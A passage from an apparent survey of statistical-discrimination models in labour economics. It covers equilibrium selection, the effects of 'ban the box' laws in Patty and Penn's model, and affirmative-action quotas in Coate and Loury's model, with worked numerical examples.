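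Van Damme treats the cases for ignoring context and for admitting it as coherent but incompatible points of view. It seems reasonable to require a theory of how perfectly rational strangers should play to ignore names. But employers and workers already know a great deal about race, caste and gender, so whether they ignore these labels when forming expectations is an empirical question.

### When people disagree about which equilibrium is best

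Fang and Moro show that the common ranking still holds when employers compete for workers, provided the value of each worker's output does not depend on the other workers. Employers then pay each worker the value of the output they expect from that worker. When more of a group is qualified, expected output, and therefore the wage, is at least as high at every test result. Workers who make the same choice in both equilibria therefore gain. Workers who qualify only in the better equilibrium also gain, because they could have stayed unqualified at the new wages but chose to pay for training.

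But the ranking can also depend on payments that affect nobody's choices. Suppose that in the training game the government pays 3 to every worker who gets no skilled post, whether or not they have trained, and ignore the taxes that pay for it. A worker still gains 2 by training if there is a post and loses 1 if there is none, so the equilibria are the same as before. But workers now get 3 in the equilibrium without training and 2 in the one with it, while employers still get 0 and 2 respectively. Workers and employers now prefer different equilibria, so Pareto efficiency can't be used to select one.

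A similar problem arises if one group gains from another's low investment. Suppose that every worker gets 2 if both groups train, but skilled workers are worth more when they are scarce, so trained workers get 2.5 if only their own group trains. Each group would then rather be the only one to train, so no equilibrium is best for everyone.

Fang and Moro describe a 2004 model by Andrea Moro and Peter Norman in which wages respond in roughly this way. Firms need both skilled and unskilled work, so B workers have less to gain from qualifying as more W workers qualify. B workers cannot simply join W workers in a better equilibrium, because wages would change if they did. Because the groups are linked in this way, the proof for separable groups does not apply to them.

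### Whether people would reach the best equilibrium unaided

Even if everyone agrees on the best equilibrium, people will play it only if they are confident enough that others will too. In the training game each side needs to think the chance is better than one-third. Now change both losses from 1 to 3, so that a trained worker without a post loses 3, as does an employer who opens a post and gets an untrained worker. If *p* is the chance that the other side acts, meaning that it trains or opens a post, the expected payoff from acting is

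2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3,

which is positive only if *p* is more than 60%. The same two stable equilibria exist, and both sides still prefer the one with training, but it is now much riskier to aim for.

Harsanyi and Selten used two criteria that can select different equilibria in such a game. Payoff dominance favours the equilibrium that gives every player more, which here is the Pareto-efficient one. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure which of the two the others expect. For a game with two players and two actions each, van Damme gives a simple test, which is to multiply together the losses each player would suffer by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

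| | Both losses are 1 | Both losses are 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that each side needs | one-third | 60% |
| Product for the good equilibrium | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Product for the bad equilibrium | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Payoff-dominant equilibrium | good | good |
| Risk-dominant equilibrium | good | bad |

The two criteria select different equilibria once the losses exceed 2. Someone who thinks the other side is equally likely to act or not then does better by staying out. With losses of 3, for example, acting would give them an average payoff of −0.5.

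Both criteria ignore group labels, so neither can distinguish between identical groups. Risk dominance has the further advantage that the government payment of 3 would not affect it, because the payment does not change what anyone loses by leaving an equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless gave priority to payoff dominance because they assumed that rational players can rely on collective rationality. Van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing. In a later paper (1995), cited in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), Harsanyi himself argued that theorists should not simply assume Pareto dominance.

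**Global games.** People may end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium even when they are almost certain that another would be better for everyone. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) reached this conclusion in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* by assuming that players observe the payoffs with a small error. To apply their argument to the training game, let acting give a payoff of θ if the other side also acts and θ − 5 if it does not, and let staying out give 0. The game with losses of 3 is the case where θ is 2. Suppose that θ could also be much higher or lower, and that each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it.

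A worker whose estimate is well below 0 will not train, because training would not pay even with a post. Now consider a worker whose estimate is almost exactly 0. The employer's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, and an employer with a lower estimate will open no post. The worker's chance of a post is therefore no better than about one-half, which makes the expected payoff from training about −2.5 at most. This worker stays out as well. Employers can work this out, and so can workers about employers, so nobody acts on an estimate near 0. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher estimates, and it continues upwards until an even chance is just enough to make acting worthwhile:

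½θ + ½(θ − 5) = 0, which gives θ = 2.5.

When θ is above 5, acting is better whatever the other side does. Reasoning downwards from there also stops at 2.5. So nobody acts when θ is 2, although both sides are almost certain that they would each get 2 by acting together. With losses of 1, the lower payoff is θ − 3 and the threshold is 1.5, so both sides act when θ is 2. In both cases they play the risk-dominant equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that this happens in every game with two players and two actions each, as the errors approach zero.

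The argument is less decisive for a labour market, which has many more players. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003) extends it to any number of players and actions, as long as people have more reason to act when others do more. Small errors again leave a single equilibrium, but which one may depend on fine details of the errors. Coate and Loury's model also does not always meet the paper's condition, because an easier standard can give workers less reason to qualify.

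Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare consider players who share a public forecast of θ and also have private estimates. If the forecast remains precise enough as the private errors shrink, the threshold can lie anywhere between the two extremes, depending on the forecast. Two groups with the same payoffs but different public forecasts could then face different thresholds, so a group's reputation might affect the outcome after all.

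If workers and employers could talk before choosing, they might agree to play the better equilibrium. Aumann disputed this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). His argument concerns games like the stag hunt, in which two hunters catch a stag only if they cooperate. In van Damme's version, each gets 4 if they hunt the stag together and 2 if they both hunt smaller game. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each hunter therefore wants the other to hunt the stag, whatever they intend to do themselves. Even a hunter who plans to hunt smaller game will promise to hunt the stag, so the other learns nothing from the promise.

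Clark and colleagues recount that Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if people decide what to do before they speak, but much less clearly so if they speak first. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, suspected that talk would often lead the hunters to choose the stag despite Aumann's argument, although they also thought that talk does not generally lead to efficiency. Clark and colleagues' own experiment gave Aumann some support, since talk helped much less in a game of this kind than in one where his argument does not apply.

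Aumann's argument does not apply to the training game. A worker who does not train gets 0 whether or not the employer opens a post, so gains nothing by falsely promising to train. In the three-result example, however, a quarter of unqualified workers get the better job if employers accept unclear results, so workers would promise to qualify whether or not they meant it. Employers who intend to refuse unclear results would also encourage workers to qualify, because more workers would then pass. A cohort of workers who have not yet met their employers also has no obvious way to make an agreement with them.

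### Keeping the same rule when a policy changes

A policy can change which equilibria exist and which of them people play. Patty and Penn isolate the first effect by assuming that people always play the Pareto-efficient equilibrium. This is a sensible way to learn how hiding a marker alters incentives, but it leaves out anything a policy might achieve by changing what people expect of one another.

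Assuming that the efficient equilibrium is selected also rules out lasting effects from a temporary policy. If the equilibrium depends only on current fundamentals, the outcome returns to what it was once the policy ends and the fundamentals do the same. Van Damme describes Harsanyi and Selten's requirement as a strong form of history-independence. Coate and Loury asked whether minorities could keep the gains from affirmative action without the policy becoming permanent. Under the efficient rule, identical groups would be equal before the policy began, and any change it made would disappear when it ended.

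Suppose instead that past behaviour influences selection, and that B is in the bad equilibrium of the three-result example. A temporary subsidy persuades employers to accept B workers with unclear results. If the next cohort expects this, 60% of its members qualify, and employers have good reason to keep accepting unclear results after the subsidy stops. Whether the subsidy has a permanent effect therefore depends on the selection rule.

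A government has reason to eliminate a bad equilibrium only if people might otherwise play it. Fang and Moro describe a scheme for doing so that Kim-Sau Chung proposed in 1999. When workers in a group decide whether to train, they can also buy unemployment insurance on terms that appeal only to those who think they are likely to be unemployed. If enough of them buy it, the government subsidizes employers who hire from the group. Chung showed that such a scheme can eliminate the bad equilibrium in Coate and Loury's model without creating another undesirable one.

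## Theory: hiding a group marker from employers with the selection rule held fixed

Many employers in the United States ask applicants to tick a box on the application form if they have a criminal conviction. Campaigners want to "ban the box" to give people with convictions a fairer chance of a job. The resulting laws make employers delay the question until later in hiring, usually the background check (*Testing Common Causality of Covariates*, 2026). Patty and Penn note that some large employers, including Starbucks, Target and Walmart, have dropped the box voluntarily. The measured effects of the laws are mixed, and *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* finds that estimates differ between two national surveys.

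If a group label determines which equilibrium is played, hiding the label from employers could change the outcome by changing the equilibrium selected. If the selection rule ignores the label, any effect of a ban on seeing it must arise in another way. *Ban The Box?* (Patty and Penn, *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*, 2023) examines what a ban can still do when people always play the Pareto-efficient equilibrium.

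### The model

Group 1 consists of people without a conviction and group 2 of people with one. As before, a group's potential, now written *p*, is the share of its members whose cost of qualifying is low (*c*L, which is less than the wage *w*). The other members never qualify. Patty and Penn suppose that people with a conviction are less likely to have had the chance to acquire job skills, so group 1 has the higher potential. Unlike employers in Coate and Loury's model, these employers therefore have a reason to want to know a worker's group.

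Each worker learns their own cost and decides whether to qualify. The employer sees a test result, and the box if there is one, then decides whether to hire. A qualified worker produces output worth *B*, an unqualified worker produces nothing, and the employer pays *w* to anyone it hires. *B* is now an amount of money, no longer a group.

| | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified worker | φ1 | 1 − φ1 | 0 |
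| Unqualified worker | 0 | 1 − φ0 | φ0 |

The test identifies a qualified worker as qualified with probability φ1 and an unqualified worker as unqualified with probability φ0.

**The employer's decision.** Employers hire everyone who passes and nobody who fails. Hiring a worker with an unclear result gains them *B* − *w* if the worker is qualified and costs them *w* if not. The best an employer can hope for is that all of a group's low-cost workers have qualified, which makes the qualified share *p*. Even then, accepting unclear results pays only if

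(1 − φ1) × *p* × (*B* − *w*) ≥ (1 − φ0) × (1 − *p*) × *w*.

Solving for *p* gives the lowest potential at which an employer might accept unclear results:

pE\* = *w*(1 − φ0) ÷ [*B*(1 − φ1) + *w*(φ1 − φ0)].

**The worker's decision.** As in the earlier examples, the gain from qualifying depends on how employers treat unclear results. It is *w*φ1 if employers refuse them, because only a pass then brings a job, and *w*φ0 if employers accept them, because only a fail then rules one out. If employers accept a share η of them, the gain is

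*w*[φ1 + η(φ0 − φ1)].

Low-cost workers compare this gain with *c*L. Patty and Penn call a test negatively informative if *w*φ0 is above *c*L and *w*φ1 is below it. With such a test, low-cost workers qualify if employers are lenient about unclear results but not if employers are strict. They call a test positively informative in the opposite case, where low-cost workers qualify under strict employers but not under lenient ones.

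### Which equilibria exist

Patty and Penn's first proposition lists every equilibrium. In a full-qualification equilibrium, all low-cost workers qualify, and in a zero-qualification equilibrium, nobody does. In a mixed equilibrium, some low-cost workers qualify and employers accept some unclear results.

| Test | Potential above pE\* | Potential below pE\* |
|---|---|---|
| Negatively informative | full (unclear results accepted), mixed and zero | zero |
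| Positively informative | mixed | full (unclear results refused) |
| Both accuracies high enough | full (unclear results accepted) | full (unclear results refused) |
| Both accuracies too low | zero | zero |

Only one cell of the table contains more than one equilibrium, the cell where the test is negatively informative and the potential is above pE\*. A selection rule therefore affects the outcome only in that case.

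The list leaves out an outcome in which nobody qualifies and employers reject even workers who pass. Patty and Penn exclude it with a stricter definition of equilibrium. Since only qualified workers can pass, an employer who sees a pass must conclude that the worker is qualified, even if the employer expected nobody to qualify.

Suppose *B* = 2, *w* = 1, *c*L = 0.5, φ0 = 0.6 and φ1 = 0.3. The test is negatively informative because φ0 is above 0.5 and φ1 is below it. The threshold is 0.4 ÷ 1.1, or about 36.4%. A group with a potential of 60% is above the threshold and has three equilibria.

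| | Full | Mixed | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group qualified | 60% | 36.4% | 0 |
| Share of unclear results accepted | all | two-thirds | none |
| Low-cost worker's average payoff | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0 |
| High-cost worker's average payoff | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Employer's average payoff per applicant | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, employers accept two-thirds of workers with unclear results. This makes qualifying worth 0.5, which leaves low-cost workers indifferent about whether to qualify. Because 36.4% of the group is qualified, a worker with an unclear result is as likely to be qualified as not, so employers are indifferent about accepting such workers. As in the earlier examples, this equilibrium is unstable.

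Everyone in the table does best under full qualification, as Patty and Penn's ranking implies. Employers only break even on unclear results in the mixed equilibrium but profit from them under full qualification, where more workers also pass. High-cost workers benefit because employers hire them after every unclear result. Nobody earns anything in the zero-qualification equilibrium.

Removing the box replaces two groups with a single pool of applicants. If γ is group 1's share of applicants, the pool's potential is

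*p* = γ*p*1 + (1 − γ)*p*2.

Employers compare this average with pE\*, and every low-cost worker faces the same hiring policy. Because Patty and Penn always select the efficient equilibrium, the box never determines which equilibrium is played. They observe that in Coate and Loury's model, the effect of a ban would depend on which equilibrium people played after the box was removed.

### Two groups with the same potential

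Suppose the two groups are equal in size, each has a potential of 50%, and everything else is as in the worked case. The pool then also has a potential of 50%, so a ban leaves the fundamentals unchanged. Any deterministic label-blind rule therefore selects the same equilibrium for both groups and for the pool, and the ban has no effect.

Patty and Penn's first corollary extends this result to groups that differ only slightly. Under the efficient rule, a ban can affect the outcome only if pE\* lies between the two groups' potentials. If both groups are on the same side of this threshold, so is the pool, and employers treat everybody as before. Their second corollary shows that a ban also has no effect if the test is too weak to make qualifying worthwhile.

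In the next case, the group label determines which equilibrium is played. Group 1 is in the full-qualification equilibrium and group 2 is in the zero-qualification one, although their potentials are equal. Workers receive an average payoff of 0.45 in group 1 and 0 in group 2, and employers average 0.15 per applicant. A ban then has three possible outcomes.

| Equilibrium after the ban | Group 1 worker (0.45 before) | Group 2 worker (0 before) | Employer (0.15 before) |
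|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Mixed | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ban ends the inequality between the groups in every row, but it can do so by raising group 2 or by lowering group 1, and the fundamentals do not determine which. Under the efficient rule, the groups would have been equal even before the ban.

### Two groups with different potentials

Under the efficient rule, a ban can matter when the groups really differ. For example, group 1 might have a potential of 60% and group 2 a potential of 30%, with equal numbers of applicants.

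While employers can see the box, all the low-cost workers in group 1 qualify and employers accept the group's unclear results. Only 30% of group 2 are low-cost workers, which is below the threshold of 36.4%. Even if they all qualified, employers would refuse the group's unclear results, because a worker with one would have only a 43% chance of being qualified. Qualifying is then worth 0.3 and costs a low-cost worker 0.5, so nobody in group 2 qualifies.

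Without the box, employers see a pool with a potential of 45%. If all the low-cost workers qualify, an applicant with an unclear result has a 59% chance of being qualified, so employers accept such applicants. Qualifying is now worth 0.6 to low-cost workers in both groups.

| | With the box | After a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: share qualified | 60% | 60% |
| Group 2: share qualified | 0 | 30% |
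| Group 1: share hired | 76% | 76% |
| Group 2: share hired | 0 | 58% |
| Group 1 worker's average payoff | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Group 2 worker's average payoff | 0 | 0.43 |
| Employer's average payoff per applicant | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Employers earn more without the box, even though they know less about each applicant. They earn 0.44 from each group 1 applicant either way, so the difference comes from group 2. Of every 100 group 2 applicants, 9 now pass the test and bring in 1 each. Another 49 have unclear results, and hiring them loses 7 overall because 21 are qualified and 28 are not. The net gain is 2 per 100 group 2 applicants, or 0.02 each.

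An employer who could see the box would avoid the loss by rejecting group 2 applicants with unclear results. But group 2 workers would foresee this and stop qualifying, so the employer would also lose the gain from those who pass. Promising to be lenient would not help, because the employer would do better to break the promise once the workers had trained. Patty and Penn therefore describe the ban as a commitment device. It makes employers treat group 2 leniently by preventing them from identifying its members.

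Their model has only one employer. With many, each has less reason to remove the box voluntarily, since one employer's policy does not affect training. Suppose one employer in this example removes the box while all the others keep using it. Nobody in group 2 has qualified, so only 30% of this employer's applicants are qualified. It has to reject all applicants with unclear results, and its average payoff falls from 0.22 to 0.09. A law that binds all employers could produce the gain that one employer acting voluntarily would not.

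The employer's gain also depends on group 2's potential. If this were 20% instead of 30%, the pool would have a potential of 40% and employers would still accept unclear results after a ban, but they would lose 0.12 on each group 2 applicant. Their average payoff would fall from 0.22 to 0.16. Patty and Penn's Propositions 5 and 6 cover both cases. With a negatively informative test and a pool above the threshold, a ban helps group 2 and leaves group 1 unchanged. Employers break even on group 2 when its potential is

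*w*(1 − φ0) ÷ (*B* − *w*φ0),

which is about 28.6% here. They gain from the ban if group 2's potential is above this level and lose if it is below.

The effect of a ban also depends on the groups' relative sizes. If the potentials are again 60% and 30% but group 1 makes up only a tenth of applicants, the pool's potential is 33%, which is below the threshold. After a ban, employers refuse unclear results from everyone, low-cost workers no longer have reason to qualify, and hiring stops. Group 2 is no worse off, because nobody in it had a job before. Workers in group 1 lose 0.46 on average, and employers lose the 0.044 they were earning per applicant. By Proposition 4, a ban makes group 1 and the employer worse off and helps nobody whenever the test is negatively informative and the pool's potential is below the threshold. In this example, the pool is below the threshold when group 1 makes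 up less than about 21% of applicants. Patty and Penn infer that a ban may do least for employment in lines of work where most applicants come from disadvantaged groups.

Such a collapse might not last if applicants could volunteer information. Workers in group 1 would want to tell employers that they had no conviction, and employers would soon take silence to mean that an applicant had one. The outcome would then be the same as with the box.

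A ban can help everyone even when both groups have the same potential. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Online Appendices for Ban The Box?*, give two examples in which that potential is one-third. In one, employers dislike hiring from group 2, so they value a qualified worker at 2 from group 1 but at about 1.58 from group 2. In the other, the test is worse at exposing unqualified workers in group 2. With the box, nobody in group 2 qualifies in either example. If group 1 is large enough, a ban leads employers to accept applicants with unclear results from both groups, and they earn a little from group 2. (In the example with distaste, they earn 1/36 per applicant. The appendix prints 1/8, which is an arithmetic error.) Both examples use a negatively informative test.

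### The same ban under other selection rules

The improvement in the case with equal numbers and potentials of 60% and 30% comes from comparing the best equilibrium when the box is allowed to the best one when it is banned. Suppose instead that people always play the worst equilibrium available. This rule is also label-blind, and an analyst can apply it just as consistently. Nobody then qualifies with or without the box, so all payoffs are zero and the ban has no effect.

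With a negatively informative test, zero qualification is always an equilibrium, whatever the potential, so the worst outcome is possible for each group separately and for the pool. Under the worst-equilibrium rule, any ban with such a test can therefore neither produce the gains in Propositions 5 and 6 nor cause the damage in Proposition 4.

Few analysts would adopt the worst-equilibrium rule for its own sake, but risk dominance gives the same answer here. It compares what players lose by leaving each equilibrium unilaterally. With the box, group 1's choice can be treated as a game between a worker and an employer. A low-cost worker who leaves the full-qualification equilibrium loses 0.1, and an employer who leaves it loses 0.26. For leaving the zero-qualification equilibrium, the losses are 0.2 for the worker and 0.4 for the employer. The products of these losses are 0.026 for full qualification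 and 0.08 for zero qualification, so zero qualification, with the larger product, is risk-dominant. It is also risk-dominant for the pool, and would be with these accuracies and costs even if a group's potential were 100%. An analyst who thought that people avoid risky equilibria would therefore predict no hiring before or after the ban.

A third possible rule is that people play the mixed equilibrium wherever it exists. A ban would then raise the payoff of workers in group 2 from 0 to 0.27, leave that of workers in group 1 at 0.27, and raise the employer's average payoff from about 0.05 to 0.11. No one would be worse off, as under the efficient rule, but the mixed equilibrium is unstable and so a poor guide to what would last.

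None of these rules depends on the past. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends Coate and Loury's model without choosing an equilibrium in advance. In each round, the employer sets the best hiring rule given the current share of qualified workers in each group, and the next cohort of workers responds to that rule. The equilibrium the market reaches can depend on where it starts.

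Under this process, the ban has the opposite effect. Before the ban, 60% of group 1 is qualified and nobody in group 2 is, so the employers' new pool of applicants is 30% qualified. This is below the 36.4% at which they would accept applicants with unclear results, so they reject them. The next cohort sees that qualifying is worth only 0.3, and from then on nobody qualifies. The outcome that Patty and Penn predict occurs only if employers expect group 2 to start qualifying and act on that expectation before seeing any sign of it, or if group 1 is at least 61% of applicants, which puts the pool above the threshold from the start.

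| How the equilibrium is selected | Group 1 worker, before and after | Group 2 worker, before and after | Employer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best equilibrium | 0.46, 0.46 | 0, 0.43 | 0.22, 0.23 |
| Mixed equilibrium where it exists | 0.27, 0.27 | 0, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.11 |
| Worst or risk-dominant equilibrium | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Best before the ban, then adjustment from existing shares | 0.46, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.22, 0 |

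Unlike the others, the last row does not keep one rule throughout, so it mixes the two effects that Patty and Penn set out to separate. In this example, though, their assumption is a fragile basis for forecasting what a law would do, because employers would gain 0.01 per applicant if everybody moved to the new best equilibrium but lose 0.22 if beliefs started from what employers have already seen.

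Liu and colleagues also find that the opposite policy, letting an employer use a separate rule for each group, can hurt a group that starts with few qualified workers if its rule gives members less reason to qualify than a common rule would. In the worked case, group 2 is in this position as long as the box stays. The starting point matters much less if some rule can identify qualified workers perfectly in every group, because there is then only one equilibrium in which anyone qualifies, and in it everyone whose cost of qualifying is below the reward does so.

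Training subsidies can avoid the selection problem. Liu and colleagues find that they raise the equilibrium share of qualified workers in a disadvantaged group even when no perfect test exists. In the worked case, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.2 for each worker who qualifies would bring low-cost workers' cost of qualifying below 0.3. They would then qualify even if employers rejected workers with unclear test results, so the equilibrium in which no one qualifies would no longer exist for either group or for the pool.

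### Tests that mainly confirm qualified workers

With a positively informative test, each group and the pool have only one equilibrium, so the selection rule makes no difference. Swapping the two accuracies in the worked case, so that φ0 is 0.3 and φ1 is 0.6, raises the threshold pE\* to about 63.6%. If employers refuse unclear results, qualifying is worth 0.6 and all the low-cost workers qualify. If employers accept them, an unqualified worker has a 70% chance of a job, so qualifying is worth only 0.3 and nobody qualifies.

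In a group with a potential above 63.6%, exactly 63.6% of workers qualify in equilibrium, and employers accept a third of unclear results. If all the low-cost workers qualified, employers would want to accept unclear results, but then nobody would want to qualify. In a group with a potential below 63.6%, all the low-cost workers qualify and employers refuse every unclear result.

Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and group 1 has a potential of 80% and group 2 a potential of 40%. The pool's potential is then 60%, which is below the threshold, so after a ban employers reject all workers with unclear results. Nothing changes for group 2. In group 1, the qualified share rises from 63.6% to 80%, but the workers are worse off. Each had an expected payoff of 0.23 with the box, but now low-cost workers get 0.1 and high-cost workers get nothing. Employers earn more from group 1 because more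 of its members pass the test, and their average payoff across both groups rises from 0.31 to 0.36. The ban again commits employers to a policy they could not otherwise sustain, but this time the policy is strict.

Patty and Penn prove this result as Proposition 2. When the test is positively informative and the pool is below the threshold, the employer gains from a ban and workers in group 1 lose. But the proposition is worded the wrong way round, with the employer preferring the box and workers preferring the ban. The mistake appears in the August 2022 working paper and remains in the journal's online appendix. The algebra under the proposition in their appendix shows that the employer's payoff from group 1 is higher after a ban whenever that group's potential is above pE\*. A chart in their February 2022 draft also shows that a ban hurts group 1 and helps the employer in this case.

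If group 1 makes up three-quarters of applicants instead of half, the pool's potential is 70% and the ban works out better for workers. Employers now accept a third of all applicants with unclear results. Workers in group 1 still expect 0.23, and those in group 2 expect the same, whereas with the box the low-cost workers in group 2 got 0.1 and the others nothing. The employer's average payoff rises from 0.35 to 0.38. Proposition 3 generalizes this case: with a positively informative test and a pool above the threshold, a ban benefits group 2 and the employer and leaves group 1 no worse off. This is Patty and Penn's strongest support for the claim that a ban can be better for everyone, because it does not depend on people coordinating on the best of several equilibria.

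Even this result depends on a pass proving that a worker is qualified. Patty and Penn write that their analysis still holds if unqualified workers occasionally pass, provided that this is rare. The equilibria they describe survive this change, but it also creates new ones, as the three-result test did in Coate and Loury's model. If 1 in 100 unqualified workers passes by luck, employers who believe that less than about 1.6% of a group is qualified will refuse even those who pass. Nobody then qualifies, so the belief is correct. The stricter definition of equilibrium no longer excludes this outcome, because a pass can now come from an unqualified worker. Propositions 2 and 3 would then need a selection rule too, though only to rule out the equilibria in which almost nobody qualifies.

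In the remaining case, both accuracies are high enough to make qualifying worthwhile. Low-cost workers then qualify however employers treat unclear results, so a ban cannot improve anyone's incentives and only deprives the employer of useful information.

| Test | Pool below pE\* | Pool above pE\* | Depends on the selection rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positively informative | group 1 loses, employer gains (Proposition 2) | group 2 and employer gain (Proposition 3) | no |
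| Negatively informative | group 1 and employer lose (Proposition 4) | group 2 gains, employer gains or loses (Propositions 5 and 6) | yes |
| Both accuracies high enough | group 1 and employer lose | group 2 gains, employer loses | no |
| Both accuracies too low | no effect | no effect | no |

The table assumes that pE\* lies between the two groups' potentials and that employers never learn who has a conviction. Real laws usually let employers ask later, often after a conditional offer, and Patty and Penn leave aside the effect of this timing. An employer who could still withdraw an offer from a group 2 worker with an unclear result would not be committed to leniency, and workers in that group might again see no point in qualifying.

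### Which jobs have which kind of test

Patty and Penn suggest how the two kinds of test might correspond to real jobs. Applicants for an advanced post can often demonstrate the necessary skill directly, for example by showing that they know a particular programming language. A clear pass is then fairly common, and the test may be positively informative. Applicants for an entry-level post in a shop or in customer service can do little to prove that they will be good at the work, but several things can count against them. For example, lacking a school diploma reveals more about an applicant than having one, so the test is more likely to be negatively informative.

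If this is right, employers should be most willing to give up the box when hiring for skilled posts, since they gain from a ban there whether the pool is above or below the threshold. Patty and Penn expect the pressure for bans to centre instead on jobs that require little experience, because workers in disadvantaged groups have the most to gain and apply for these jobs more often. They think this fits the campaign so far, in which most lobbying has been aimed at entry-level and early-career positions. They also warn that a ban may do nothing for applicants with almost no work history, because employers can learn too little about them for any test to matter. Many people with a felony conviction received their first before age 25.

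The campaign has therefore concentrated on the jobs where the effect of a ban is hardest to predict from the model's fundamentals alone. In an entry-level market with a negatively informative test, the same law could bring group 2 into work, change nothing, or end hiring for both groups, depending on what workers and employers expect of one another once the box is gone.

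## Theory: when the two groups' outcomes are linked

In Coate and Loury's basic model, the groups are separable, meaning that what happens to one doesn't affect the other. Groups may instead be linked by a law, by the way firms combine different kinds of work, or by a job market in which both groups compete for the same vacancies.

### A quota as a link

Coate and Loury represent affirmative action as a requirement that employers place the same share of each group in the better job. They first consider a simpler remedy, requiring employers to treat workers with the same test result alike. Both groups would then have the same reason to qualify, and employers would come to hold the same beliefs about both. But to enforce this, a regulator would have to see everything the employer sees, including the impression a candidate made at interview. Counting how many members of each group hold the better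 job is much easier.

Suppose a share π of a group is qualified and employers set it the standard *s*. The share of the group that gets the better job is

ρ(*s*, π) = π[1 − Fq(*s*)] + (1 − π)[1 − Fu(*s*)].

Without a quota, an employer chooses the best standard for each group separately. With one, the employer has to choose the two standards together, so that

ρ(*s*B, πB) = ρ(*s*W, πW).

Workers behave as before, so a share *G*(β(*s*)) of each group qualifies. In equilibrium, employers choose the most profitable pair of standards that satisfies the quota, and their beliefs about both groups are correct.

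Coate and Loury show that, under the quota, employers act as if they paid a tax on each W worker in the better job and received a subsidy for each B worker there. If W makes up a share λ of all workers, the tax is *m*/λ and the subsidy is *m*/(1 − λ), where *m* measures how much the quota costs the employer at the margin. When B is a small group, the subsidy is much larger than the tax, so employers meet the quota mainly by lowering the standard for B and hardly change the standard for W.

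Whether this ends the inequality in skill depends on how workers respond. Let ρ̂(*s*) be the share of a group that gets the better job once its members have adjusted to the standard *s*. In any equilibrium under the quota, ρ̂(*s*B) equals ρ̂(*s*W). Coate and Loury's Proposition 2 shows that if ρ̂ always falls as the standard rises, both groups must face the same standard and have the same share of qualified workers. A higher standard excludes workers whose results were only just good enough, but where standards are low it also gives workers more reason to qualify, and qualified workers get the better job more often. Where the second effect is stronger, ρ̂ rises with the standard, so two different standards can put the same share of workers in the better job.

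As a rough guide, Coate and Loury suggest that a quota will eliminate the stereotype if the test reveals little about who is qualified, or if the average worker would find qualifying a poor investment even under the standard that rewards it most.

### The patronising equilibrium

The three-result example is in neither situation. The table shows what happens to a group as employers become more lenient towards it.

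| Employers' policy | Share qualified | Share in the better job |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only passes | 40% | 20% |
| Accept unclear results too | 60% | 70% |
| Also accept a sixth of fails | 50% | about 69% |
| Also accept a third of fails | 40% | 70% |
| Accept everyone | 0 | 100% |

Two policies put 70% of a group in the better job, one with 60% of its members qualified and the other with 40%.

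Suppose that W starts in the good equilibrium and B in the bad one, and that the government introduces a quota. To match W's 70%, employers can accept every B worker with an unclear result, which raises the share of B workers in the better job from 20% to 55%. To close the remaining gap, they can also accept a third of the B workers who fail. A qualified B worker is now certain to get the better job, but an unqualified one gets it with probability 0.5, of which 0.25 comes from unclear results and 0.25 from fails that the employer accepts anyway. Qualifying is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so 40% of B workers qualify, as before, and employers still correctly believe that B workers are less likely to be qualified.

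Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. B's share of the better jobs has more than tripled, but no B worker has changed their decision about whether to qualify. If the government withdrew the quota, employers would go back to refusing B workers with unclear results, and B's share would return to 20%.

Employers could instead meet the quota by refusing W workers with unclear results. Three-quarters of these workers are qualified, so each refusal costs an employer 0.25 on average, whereas each B worker who fails and gets the better job costs 2. Patronising B is the cheaper way to close the gap only if B workers are scarce enough:

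2(1 − λ) ≤ 0.25λ, which means that λ ≥ 8/9.

The quota can also lower employers' opinion of B. If the better job is worth 0.9 to a worker instead of 0.8, 67.5% of W and 45% of B qualify before the quota. Only 32.5% of B qualify in the patronising equilibrium, which now requires W to be at least about 83% of workers.

Coate and Loury's Proposition 4 extends the result from this crude test, where employers accept a third of outright fails, to tests with a continuous range of scores. If ρ̂ rises anywhere below the standard at which the reward for qualifying is greatest, a patronising equilibrium exists for some range of wages, employer payoffs and group sizes. If it exists for one value of λ, it also exists for every higher value.

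### The verdict on a quota depends on the selection rule

The same quota also permits an equilibrium in which the two groups are equal. If employers believe that 60% of each group is qualified, they set the same standard for both, which satisfies the quota. By the same reasoning, employers can apply any belief that was self-confirming before the quota to both groups after it, so 40% for both groups is an equilibrium too. Coate and Loury mention in a footnote the danger that a quota might end the stereotype about B by lowering employers' opinion of W.

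| | Before the quota | Patronising | Both at 60% | Both at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W workers qualified | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| B workers qualified | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| B workers in the better job | 20% | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| W worker's average payoff | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| B worker's average payoff | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Employer's average payoff per B worker | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

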